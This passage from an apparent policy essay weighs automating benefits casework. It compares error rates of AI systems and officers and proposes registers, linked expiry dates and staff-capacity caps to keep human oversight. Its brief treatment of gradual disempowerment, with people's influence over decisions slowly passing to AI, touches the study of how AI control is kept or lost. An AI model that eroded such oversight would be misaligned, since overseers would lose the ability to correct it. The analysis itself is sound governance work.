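All of these limits have drawbacks, and much of the burden would fall on people like Ms Reed. Sales cites a government claim that a typical housing development application runs to 4,000 pages and takes up to 18 months to approve. A claimant who waits four months for a careful officer's decision may be worse off than one who gets a slightly less careful decision from a machine the same day.

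Suppose the agency's system gets 2% of its 120,000 cases a year wrong, and officers would get 5% wrong. If the Director reserves a tenth of the cases for officers, that would add about 360 mistakes a year. Each would affect a family, and the Director would have chosen to allow them.

The officers might still be worth having as insurance. If a faulty update made the system wrongly refuse 20% of claimants and nobody noticed for three months, there would be about 6,000 wrong refusals. If officers who still knew the work noticed within two weeks, there would be about 900. The officers would then have prevented roughly 5,100 mistakes, as many as they cause in 14 years. On these figures, reserving cases for officers reduces mistakes overall only if such a failure happens more than once in 14 years. The Director could reduce the mistakes officers cause by having them practise on copies of real files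 while the claimant receives the system's answer, but then the system would be making every actual decision.

This arithmetic assumes that cases have right answers. There is a right answer to how much Ms Reed owes, but not to how much weight her savings should have against her lost pay. An agency can measure how often a model agrees with its officers about that weighting, but counting disagreements as errors assumes that the officers' judgment is the standard. Accuracy is therefore a very strong argument for automating findings of fact and a much weaker one for automating discretion, though the argument about speed applies to both.

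Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI will often sacrifice something valuable, and add that people will try harder to get around limits that sacrifice more. A country that gives up too much may also fall behind rivals that don't. They conclude that rules requiring human oversight will mostly be "stopgaps", though perhaps important ones on the way to something more robust.

Competitive pressure is strongest in military decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that arms control experts favour adequate human control even when it reduces efficiency, and that such control was necessary to avoid nuclear war. It suggests that each country might insist on its adversaries keeping humans in control. Rivals could therefore agree to keep humans in control in exchange for their adversaries doing the same. Benefits agencies have no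 such bargain to make, but they are not racing an enemy, so they can usually accept slower decisions.

### Keeping track of the total

Suppose that twenty agencies each automate most of their casework, and each plans to borrow 15 experienced officers from the tax office if its system fails. A court that examined any one of these plans would approve it. But if all twenty agencies use the same model and its supplier withdraws it, they will need 300 officers at once, and the tax office may have 60 to spare. Rules applied to each delegation separately would not reveal this shortfall.

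Existing public registers mostly count AI systems. A register could reveal gradual disempowerment if each entry gave the number of decisions a system made or shaped in the past year, the share that officials changed, the supplier, the staff who would take over from the system and the date they last did the work. Kulveit and colleagues want similar measures for society as a whole, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and AI's role in legal processes and policymaking. They admit that helpful assistance is hard to tell from a real loss of influence.

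Someone must also review the register and be able to act on it. Separate expiry dates don't achieve this, because a committee overseeing 200 one-year delegations would have to renew about four a week and would probably approve them with little scrutiny. If all of a department's delegations expired on the same day every three years, legislators would have to consider them together and could see how much discretion the department had given up. Refusing them all would stop the department's work, so the law would need to let legislators renew most and send some back.

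Since the Bill of Rights of 1689, the British Crown has needed Parliament's consent to keep an army in peacetime. Parliament renews that consent regularly. The renewals have become a formality, but the government must still ask for them.

A cap would be more forceful. The simplest kind limits the share of decisions that AI may make, but a parking permit would then count as much as the removal of a child, and an agency could comply by having people decide the permits while AI decided the removals. A cap based on staff capacity would be better. The law might let an agency automate any amount of work as long as its own staff, not counted in any other agency's plan, could take over a set fraction of it. Three officers could handle about a tenth of the 2,300 requests that reach Ms Reed's agency each week. If the law required a third, enough to cover the most urgent cases, the agency would need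 ten officers. A separate cap could limit how many agencies depend on one supplier.

Agencies would have an incentive to avoid a cap on automated decisions by reclassifying them. When the American government narrowed its definition of high-impact AI, 32 uses lost that label. An agency subject to a cap might similarly say that its system only advises an officer, even if the officer agrees with it 99% of the time. The cap would therefore have to cover recommendations that officials almost always accept, and the agency would have to show that its officers sometimes had good reason to disagree.
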